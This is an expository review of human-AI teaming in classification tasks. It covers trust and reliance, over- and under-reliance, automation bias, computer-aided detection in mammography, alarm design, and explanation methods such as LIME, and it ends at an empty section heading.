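# Human-AI Teaming in Classification: Interaction Design, Trust and Reliance

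## The basic arrangement: a person, a classifier and a final decision

Human-AI teaming in classification is the study of people who sort cases into categories with advice from a classifier. A classifier is a model that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a confidence score. Researchers call the person and the classifier a human-AI team, although in most studies the person sees the classifier's label and then makes the final decision. The field's central question is what makes a person follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

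Breast cancer screening already uses this arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 German sites who could choose, for each examination, whether to use a viewer with AI support. In that viewer, the radiologist reads the images first. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the software rates the examination highly suspicious, the viewer shows an alert marking the suspect region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. It is harder to know how many of the other 1,156 alerts marked a real cancer, because women who are not recalled do not get a biopsy.

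Clinics can also use the software at other points in the process. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes three options: the AI replaces one of the two radiologists who normally read each examination, it sorts examinations by expected risk before they are read, or it assists the radiologist during the reading. Most of the research on advice concerns the third option.

In a security operations centre, which monitors an organisation's networks for break-ins, analysts label alerts "malicious" or "benign". Nearly all alerts are false alarms. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. An analyst there who marked everything benign would be right about 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack. Banstola,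 Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an assistant for a university's security operations centre that looks up the evidence on an alert and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the final decision. Content moderators face a similar choice when software flags a post as a breach of a platform's rules, and so do birdwatchers when an app suggests a species for a photograph.

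Experimenters usually reduce this arrangement to a screen, a case and a few buttons, but they vary the order of events. In a concurrent design, the advice is on the screen from the start. In a sequential design, the person commits to an answer, sees the advice and then may revise. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the concurrent design because much real work contains no unaided first decision and because people may cling to their first guess. The large advantage of the sequential design is that it records what the person thought before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used a sequential procedure. Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people or crowd workers, so results from this literature may not carry over to settings such as hospitals.

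### Trust and reliance

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, which on a single case means following the advice or overriding it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting decisions.

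Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who distrusts a risk score for defendants after a bad experience but still bases a sentence on it, perhaps for lack of an alternative or to shift some of the responsibility. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

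The distinction matters because many papers use one word for both. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019 that each set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and found that explanations increased the share of the model's predictions that participants followed. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm made university admissions decisions, and found no change in the trust they reported in a survey. The apparent contradiction arises because Lai and Tan measured behaviour and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

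Whether reliance is good or bad depends on whether the advice is correct. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so measuring it requires the true labels. Banstola and colleagues report that analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of cases. This figure measures reliance, but whether that reliance was appropriate depends on how often the output was correct.

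*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that illustrates how severe over-reliance can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions and chosen the error rate. Some of those images may also have been hard anyway, but a drop of 60 points is difficult to attribute to hard images. Psychologists call the underlying tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contradictory evidence automation bias.

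The purpose of appropriate reliance on single cases is complementarity, where the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used this as the test in their experiments with explanations. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it formally: the team's error on a set of cases must be smaller than both the person's error and the AI's. They also point out that a team can meet this standard and still perform poorly. With many labels to choose from, a person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time achieve complementarity by reaching 40% together, which is still too inaccurate for diagnosis. Some researchers set a lower bar. Schoeffer and colleagues, for example, require only that the person improve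 on the AI alone, which is equivalent only if the AI is at least as accurate as the person.

### One hundred cases

A small example shows how these quantities fit together. Suppose there are two labels and 100 cases. The person, working alone, gets 70 right. The AI gets 80 right. Their successes overlap like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 58 | 12 | 70 |
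| Person wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With only two labels, the person and the AI agree whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree on 66 of the 100 cases, 58 where both are right and 8 where both are wrong, and the person can't tell from the agreement which are which. Agreement is also poor evidence of reliance, as Eckhardt and colleagues note. A person who never looked at the AI's labels would still match 66 of them.

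Definitions of over-reliance differ in how they treat the 8 shared errors. Raees and Papangelis show that under one common scheme a person who ends up wrong on such a case has over-relied, while a newer scheme excludes the case because the advice changed nothing. Schoeffer and colleagues use an overall rate instead, and say that people over-rely when they follow a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. By that standard, even someone who settled every disagreement correctly would over-rely here, since they would follow the AI on 88 cases (58, 8 and 22) when it is right on 80. In what follows, over-reliance and under-reliance refer to single cases, and the example assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

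That leaves 34 disagreements, and everything the team can gain or lose is in them. On 12 of them the person is right and the AI is wrong. Let *o* be the share of these on which the person wrongly switches to the AI's answer. On the other 22 the AI is right and the person is wrong. Let *u* be the share of these on which the person wrongly keeps their own answer. Then *o* measures over-reliance, *u* measures under-reliance, and the number of cases the team gets right is

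58 + 12(1 − *o*) + 22(1 − *u*).

Someone who always follows the AI (*o* = 1, *u* = 0) scores 80, and someone who always ignores it (*o* = 0, *u* = 1) scores 70. Someone who makes neither kind of mistake (*o* = 0, *u* = 0) scores 92, the maximum in this arrangement, because the person's own answer and the AI's are both wrong in the other 8 cases.

To beat the AI the team must score more than 80. Since 58 + 22 is already 80, the condition reduces to

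12(1 − *o*) > 22*u*.

The left side is the number of AI errors that the person corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers that the person rejects. Suppose *u* = 0.2, so the person rejects good advice on a fifth of the 22 cases and loses 4.4 of them on average. If *o* = 0.75, the person corrects only 3 of the 12 errors, and the team scores 58 + 3 + 17.6 = 78.6. That is well above the person's 70 but below the 80 that the AI would score alone. If *o* = 0.5, the person corrects 6, and the team scores 58 + 6 + 17.6 = 81.6. With *u* at 0.2, the team matches the AI alone when *o* is about 0.63.

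Suppose a person cannot tell good advice from bad and switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share *s* of all disagreements. Then *o* = *s* and *u* = 1 − *s*, and the score is 70 + 10*s*. Deferring more raises the score from 70 to at most 80, which is the AI's own accuracy. To exceed 80, the person needs some ability to tell which advice is wrong.

People have that ability only if they bring something the model lacks. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the sources of such differences. A doctor can see the patient, while the model has only the coded record, but the model has learned from far more past cases than any doctor will meet. The two may also have different targets, as when a hospital tool predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. Differences like these account for the cells with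 12 and 22 cases. Rastogi and colleagues complain that in many laboratory tasks there was no reason to expect such differences, because untrained crowd workers did jobs that call for expertise or saw exactly the information the model had.

For simplicity, the example weights every error equally. In screening, though, accepting a false alert leads to a second look and perhaps some frightening weeks for the patient, while rejecting a true one can result in a death, so a clinic might tolerate a higher *o* to reduce *u*.

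### Separate changes and trades

The example also shows why a rise in accuracy can mislead. With *o* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.2, the team scores 81.6. If a change to the screen makes people accept advice more readily across the board, so that *o* rises to 0.6 and *u* falls to 0.1, the score rises to 82.6. People are no better at spotting errors, but they defer more, and in this example the AI is right on more of the disagreements than they are. If the 12 and the 22 were swapped, making the person the stronger member, the same change would lower the score by one point. Schoeffer and colleagues argue more generally that an intervention can raise accuracy merely by getting people to follow more recommendations, and that this cannot be detected from accuracy alone.

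A recurring question throughout the field is whether a feature of an interface, such as an explanation, a confidence score or a rule about who answers first, changes *o* and *u* separately or only trades one for the other.

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People therefore rejected fewer correct recommendations but accepted more incorrect ones, although explanations had looked like a way to reduce both errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) lists the same pattern in its survey of earlier work, along with the opposite pattern, in which disagreement lowers reliance whether or not the advice is correct.

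*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who adds the AI's evidence, multiplied by a weight, to her own and picks the label that the total favours. The weight is called trust in the paper, though it describes behaviour. A higher weight makes her follow both good and bad advice more often, so how much changing it can help depends on the AI. The model's other main variable is overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. If she ignores the overlap, she counts the shared evidence twice. If she also gives the AI's evidence full weight and already has more than half of it, a more capable AI can make her less accurate, and a little under-reliance protects her.

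Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone was still more accurate than the people it helped. In a simulation, setting the dial to its best position recovered about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. Kong and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing the overlap by training the AI to supply what the person lacks, which could raise the team's accuracy even if the AI got no better.

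A change in *u* alone is possible, at least on some tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which people saw the AI's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. On the 46 questions that the AI had right, people's accuracy was 17.4 points higher than when they worked without help. On the 76 that it had wrong, accuracy was 5.3 points higher, too small a difference to distinguish from chance, but there was no sign of the fall that a trade would produce. Seeing a second option may have kept people from treating the AI's top choice as the answer. However, the AI was wrong on most of these questions, and people might treat a pair of answers quite differently when the top one is nearly always correct.

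## 1950s to 2010s: automated advisers, alarms and computer-aided detection

Psychologists compared human judgement with statistical formulas long before modern classifiers existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a trainee would succeed or a parolee would reoffend. Professionals judged the cases themselves, while a formula or table combined a few recorded facts about the same people. In all but one study, the formula was about as accurate as the professionals or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 such comparisons. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and people did clearly better in only 8 studies.

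These studies treated the person and the formula as rivals, but Meehl also considered when a person should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. In practice, people find such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula introduce more errors than they correct. In the earlier example with 100 cases, this means that 22*u* is larger than 12(1 − *o*), so the team does worse than the formula alone.

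### Watching a machine that is usually right

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch a machine that almost never fails and take over when it does, using skills they have had little chance to practice. People watching for rare events lose attention within about half an hour. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions. The same applies to a classifier that is more accurate than its user, unless the user has information that the classifier lacks.

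In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators at some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Misuse and disuse are close to over-reliance and under-reliance, but they usually describe how someone treats a whole system, while a person with a classifier has to decide whether to rely on it in each case.

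The theory in Lee and See's review helps to close that gap. It adapts a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which information about a machine produces beliefs, beliefs produce an attitude (here, trust), the attitude produces an intention, and the intention leads to an action if time and workload allow. The information may concern the machine's performance (how often it has worked), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) or its purpose (what its designers built it to do). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. For instance, a radiologist who knows only a detector's record has little other reason to trust it after a run of errors.

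Lee and See then describe three ways trust can match a machine's capability. Suppose a bird-identification app is right on 95% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones, and a birdwatcher takes equal numbers of each. If she expects it to be right about 78% of the time, her trust has good *calibration* because it matches the app's average capability. (Later work on classifiers mostly uses the word for a model's stated confidence.) *Resolution* is how much her trust changes when capability changes. If she expects the app to be right on 80% of sharp photographs and 76% of blurred ones, her resolution is poor. *Specificity* is how narrowly her trust attaches to a part of the system or a moment in time. With high functional specificity, she trusts the app more on ducks than on warblers if it identifies ducks better. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops as the light fades.

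Good calibration is not enough for complementarity. The person in the example with 100 cases could know the AI's accuracy exactly and still be unable to beat the AI, because beating it requires trusting it more in some cases than in others.

Trusting people can be better than others at noticing when automation fails. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This was one condition of one experiment, but it fits other findings that trusting people are not especially gullible. Lee and See suggest that they may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

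### The best alarm for the pair

An alarm is a classifier with two labels, and engineers had a mathematical theory of it by the 1980s. In signal detection theory, every case produces some amount of evidence. Cases with a fault produce more on average than cases without one, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages in standard deviations, *d*′, measures how well the alarm can tell them apart. The alarm sounds when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed faults but adds false alarms.

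Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and an operator as two noisy channels that partly share the same evidence. Designers usually set the threshold to best balance the alarm's own detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best result for the alarm and operator together, because the operator's response depends on workload and strategy.

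A made-up example shows how this can happen. A plant has 1,000 events, 20 of which are real faults. The alarm has a *d*′ of 2.5, and a missed fault costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The operator has time to investigate 40 alarms and picks them at random if there are more.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults that trigger the alarm | 19 | 14 |
| False alarms | 192 | 24 |
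| Cost of the alarm's own errors | 242 | 324 |
| Faults that the operator finds | 3.6 | 14 |

The alarm with the low threshold is better when judged on its own. But it goes off 211 times, and the operator investigates fewer than a fifth of these alarms, leaving most of the real faults unchecked. With the high threshold, the alarm goes off only 38 times, and the operator investigates every one.

Repeated false alarms can also make operators respond slowly or not at all, even when they have time to act, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Alarm researchers therefore distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance in this sense, which is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report.

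Whether to raise or lower the threshold has to be tested. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a conflicting course. In one experiment the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alerts. In another it missed 4 and gave 16. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better on the cursor task, so Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms are worth having. However, more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were real conflicts, so even the alert with more false alarms was right 42 times out of 58. In the plant above, only 9% of alarms are real at the low threshold. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* casts further doubt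 on the cry-wolf effect. In simulated baggage screening with an aid that was 95% reliable, false alarms hurt people's performance no more than misses did.

The same theory gives a standard for how much a person should let an aid influence them. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, compared 127 people with this standard, and their *Online Supplement 1* derives it. Let *p* be the probability that a target is present, given what the aid has just reported. If both kinds of error cost the same, the person's own threshold should lie at

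*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d*′,

where *d*′ is now the person's, and *c* is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages. Take a person with a *d*′ of 1.5, who is right 77% of the time alone, and an aid that is right 89% of the time, with targets in half the cases. When the aid reports a target, *c* is −1.4. The person should then agree unless their own evidence lies at least 1.4 standard deviations on the other side of the midpoint. When the aid reports no target, they should demand equally strong evidence before they disagree. If the two make their errors independently, the pair is right about 91% of the time, only slightly more often than the aid.

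People fell short of the standard in every condition, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. This may be because, according to the formula, people should defer most in those conditions, but they seem to move their threshold too little. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) had already found that people with an aid performed close to the two least efficient of several models for combining judgements, whether the aid gave a plain answer or a graded one. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues) reanalysed five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People helped by a face recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone.

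### Automation bias in a flight simulator

These results mostly concern under-reliance. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on over-reliance in 1999, using a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

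The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events without a prompt (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the screen. These were commission errors, and all but one student made at least one.

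Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct and about 6 fewer where it was silent or wrong. So the experiment shows that students relied too much on the aid at particular events, but not that they would have been better off without it. They also trusted the aid too little, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed most of its errors, perhaps because the joystick task left them little attention for checking. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors.

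Skitka's next experiment compared 48 individuals with 48 pairs. Some participants received extra training or had the word "Verify" added to every instruction. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the 6 events that the automated aid did not flag, whether they worked alone or in pairs and whichever training or instructions they received.

Experience did not prevent such errors either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related simulator study in which trained pilots received a false message about an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

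### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Outside the cockpit, other researchers found that some people would not use a good algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, such as predicting how well business students had done from their applications. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and how each one turned out were less likely to choose the model than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants apparently forgave a person's mistakes more easily than a model's.

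Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Participants estimated a quantity, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. Everyone received the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

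The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues' had no feedback. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with strangers, and the preference for it weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Expertise also mattered, as professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Finally, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to make a single choice for a whole set of forecasts, while Logg and colleagues' could make a partial adjustment each time. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

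Professionals who use a classifier at work are closer to the conditions that produce aversion, because they can compare its answers with their own judgement and will eventually see it fail. Both experiments measured how much people used an algorithm in general, though, and people can be willing to use one without knowing which of its answers to reject.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

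Radiology tested these ideas on a large scale. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. The software marks regions that look suspicious. The radiologist is supposed to read the images first, then look at the marks and reconsider.

Early results were promising. *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) covered 12,860 screening examinations at one centre. The radiologists found 41 cancers before they saw the software's marks and a total of 49 after, an increase of almost 20%, while the share of women they recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay extra for the software, and by 2012 American clinics used it on about 83% of screening mammograms.

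But a design like Freer and Ulissey's can only show a gain in cancers found, because the second look adds to the first. It can't show whether radiologists would have made the first reading more carefully if no software had followed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) examined that risk in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with CAD, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without it. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers chose the cases so that CAD failed to mark the right place on half of the cancers. The readers with CAD detected fewer cancers, and the difference was largest on the cancers that CAD had failed to mark. That difference could partly reflect differences between the two groups of readers, and CAD fails far less often in a clinic than it did in this test.

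Their result resembles Skitka's omission errors, but it needn't mean that the readers were careless. The formula for the ideal threshold implies that a reader should require stronger evidence when a good detector marks nothing. A perfectly rational reader will therefore miss some unmarked cancers that they would have caught without the detector, and make up for it by catching more of the marked ones. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for a similar reason. They argue that it encourages people to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes of these errors.

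Two large comparisons then tested whether CAD helped in ordinary practice. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, 7 of which adopted CAD during the study. At those 7, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by almost 20%. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance. This looks like the trade-off described earlier, in which people accept more of the software's suggestions, both right and wrong. One objection was that some facilities had only just adopted CAD, and that radiologists needed time to learn which marks to dismiss.

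Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) could answer that objection because CAD was routine by then. Their *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, and correctly cleared 91.6% and 91.4% of healthy women. CAD no longer added false alarms, but it showed no benefit either. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways detected a significantly smaller share of cancers with CAD. The software was not assigned at random, so differences between clinics or patients may have affected the results, but they seem unlikely to have hidden a gain of 20%.

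The low base rate of cancer was part of the problem. Screening finds about 4 cancers in 1,000 examinations, so software that leaves one false mark on each examination produces 250 false marks for every cancer. Radiologists learned to dismiss nearly all of the false marks, but they also dismissed some true ones.

CAD did better when it replaced the second of two human readers. In Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) compared two readers with one reader using CAD in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*. Of 227 cancers, pairs of readers detected 199 and single readers with CAD detected 198, though the single readers recalled slightly more women. Later trials of deep-learning software also often changed who read which scan.

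### Teammate or tool

The idea of software as a teammate, which few radiologists would have applied to CAD, came from research on aircraft and military systems, where machines were starting to act on their own. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), an expert committee's report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, traces the idea back at least to a 1995 work by Taylor and Reising. The committee adopts a broad definition of a team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task.

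Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has long studied interface design, objects to calling software a "teammate". He argues that designers cannot deliver a perfect teammate and that promising one will mislead and disappoint users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the software serves a person's goals and that the person remains in control.

The committee agrees that people should have authority over the AI and that current systems fall well short of good teammates. But it argues that team members need not have equal status, and points out that soldiers already work in teams with animals. In its view, teaming depends on interdependence. A soldier relies on a map, but the map has no part of the task to carry out and cannot adapt to what the soldier does. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision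 Support Systems*, add that critics often confuse whether a person *sees* the AI as a teammate with whether the two interact so closely that no one can divide the result into separate contributions. Cohen and colleagues call the second property "teamness", and it does not require the software to seem human.

By the committee's test, a classifier that displays a label and waits is closer to the map. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers that use the term and finds five main kinds of team with little in common. In the largest group, with 18 studies, an AI advises one person, who decides. In other studies, a human pilot and photographer fly reconnaissance missions with an AI navigator, or a person and an AI play a football video game together. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one kind to another, and they ask researchers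 to report how the members depend on one another and who leads. For classification, reporting these details seems more useful than agreeing on what to call the arrangement.

In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat making AI a teammate as a goal. They reviewed 24 recent works, found that current systems remain largely passive, and call for AI that adapts to its user and negotiates who has authority. But an experiment they cite, by Cho and colleagues, suggests that a tool can be enough. People checking the alignment of medical images caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms with AI support than without it, while their reported trust in the system stayed the same.

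## 2016 to 2020: explanations and confidence scores appear beside the prediction

Computer-aided detection marked suspicious regions on a mammogram but didn't give the radiologist a reason. The neural networks that followed in the 2010s were more accurate but harder to inspect, because their output depended on millions of learned numbers. Researchers therefore began to show an explanation with each prediction, such as the words or image regions that had influenced it most.

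*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) made the best-known case for showing explanations beside predictions. In its example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The display lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor already knows a lot about flu, so she can accept the prediction if the reasons make medical sense and reject it if they don't. If this works, it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

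The argument holds only if wrong predictions tend to come with visibly bad reasons and the person knows enough to recognise them. Neither condition is guaranteed. A model can make a correct prediction for a silly reason, or a wrong one for a reason that looks sensible.

Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted people to judge whole models this way. They trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. Explanations showed that it depended on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate.

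### How the explanations work

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time and works with any classifier. It builds a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the classifier only on inputs close to the case in question. For a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probabilities. It then looks for a short list of words, each with a weight, that best reproduces those probabilities. Formally, it minimises

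Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

over all the copies *z*, where *f* is the classifier's probability, *g* is the surrogate's, and π gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Suppose a classifier gives a hotel review a 90% probability of being fake. Removing the word "my" lowers the probability to 60%, removing "Chicago" lowers it to 85%, and removing both lowers it to 55%. A surrogate that starts at 55% and adds 30 points for "my" and 5 for "Chicago" matches all four results. The display would then highlight "my" strongly and "Chicago" faintly.

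A sum like this fits badly if the classifier responds only to certain combinations of words. Greying out patches also can't explain why a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", because the sepia covers the whole image. And since LIME chooses its deletions at random, its explanation is an estimate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

Other explanations take different forms. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, made mock-ups of four of them for Merlin, an app that identifies birds:

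- A heatmap colours the regions of the photograph that mattered most to the prediction. The equivalent for text is highlighted words.
- An example-based explanation shows photographs from the training data that the model treats as most similar to the user's.
- A concept-based explanation lists named features, such as a long beak, as evidence for or against the species.
- A prototype-based explanation draws boxes around parts of the bird and pairs each with a similar part of a training photograph.

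The 20 Merlin users Kim and colleagues interviewed liked the last two best, because they resemble how birdwatchers explain identifications to one another. Several expected to use explanations to decide when to believe the app. One, for example, would be more sceptical if the app listed a long beak on a bird that had a short one. Before seeing the mock-ups, several had also asked for something simpler, the app's confidence in its answer. But the interviews covered only what people expected to do, and the study did not measure whether they relied on the app in practice.

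### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people using a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever the background was snowy or light.

They showed 10 of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

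| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

The students, however, were judging a whole classifier with one glaring flaw. Someone who works with a decent classifier has the harder job of finding the few wrong answers among many right ones. Ribeiro and colleagues tested single predictions only with simulated users. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and assumed that the user would recognise all of them. Under that assumption, LIME was better than three alternatives at exposing predictions that depended on those words. This is evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but real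 users have to work out for themselves which words are untrustworthy.

The case for using explanations to inspect models was stronger. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading words from the religion data and trained a second classifier. It was less accurate than the first on the original test posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers were good at picking the second, while anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the first.

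### Deceptive hotel reviews

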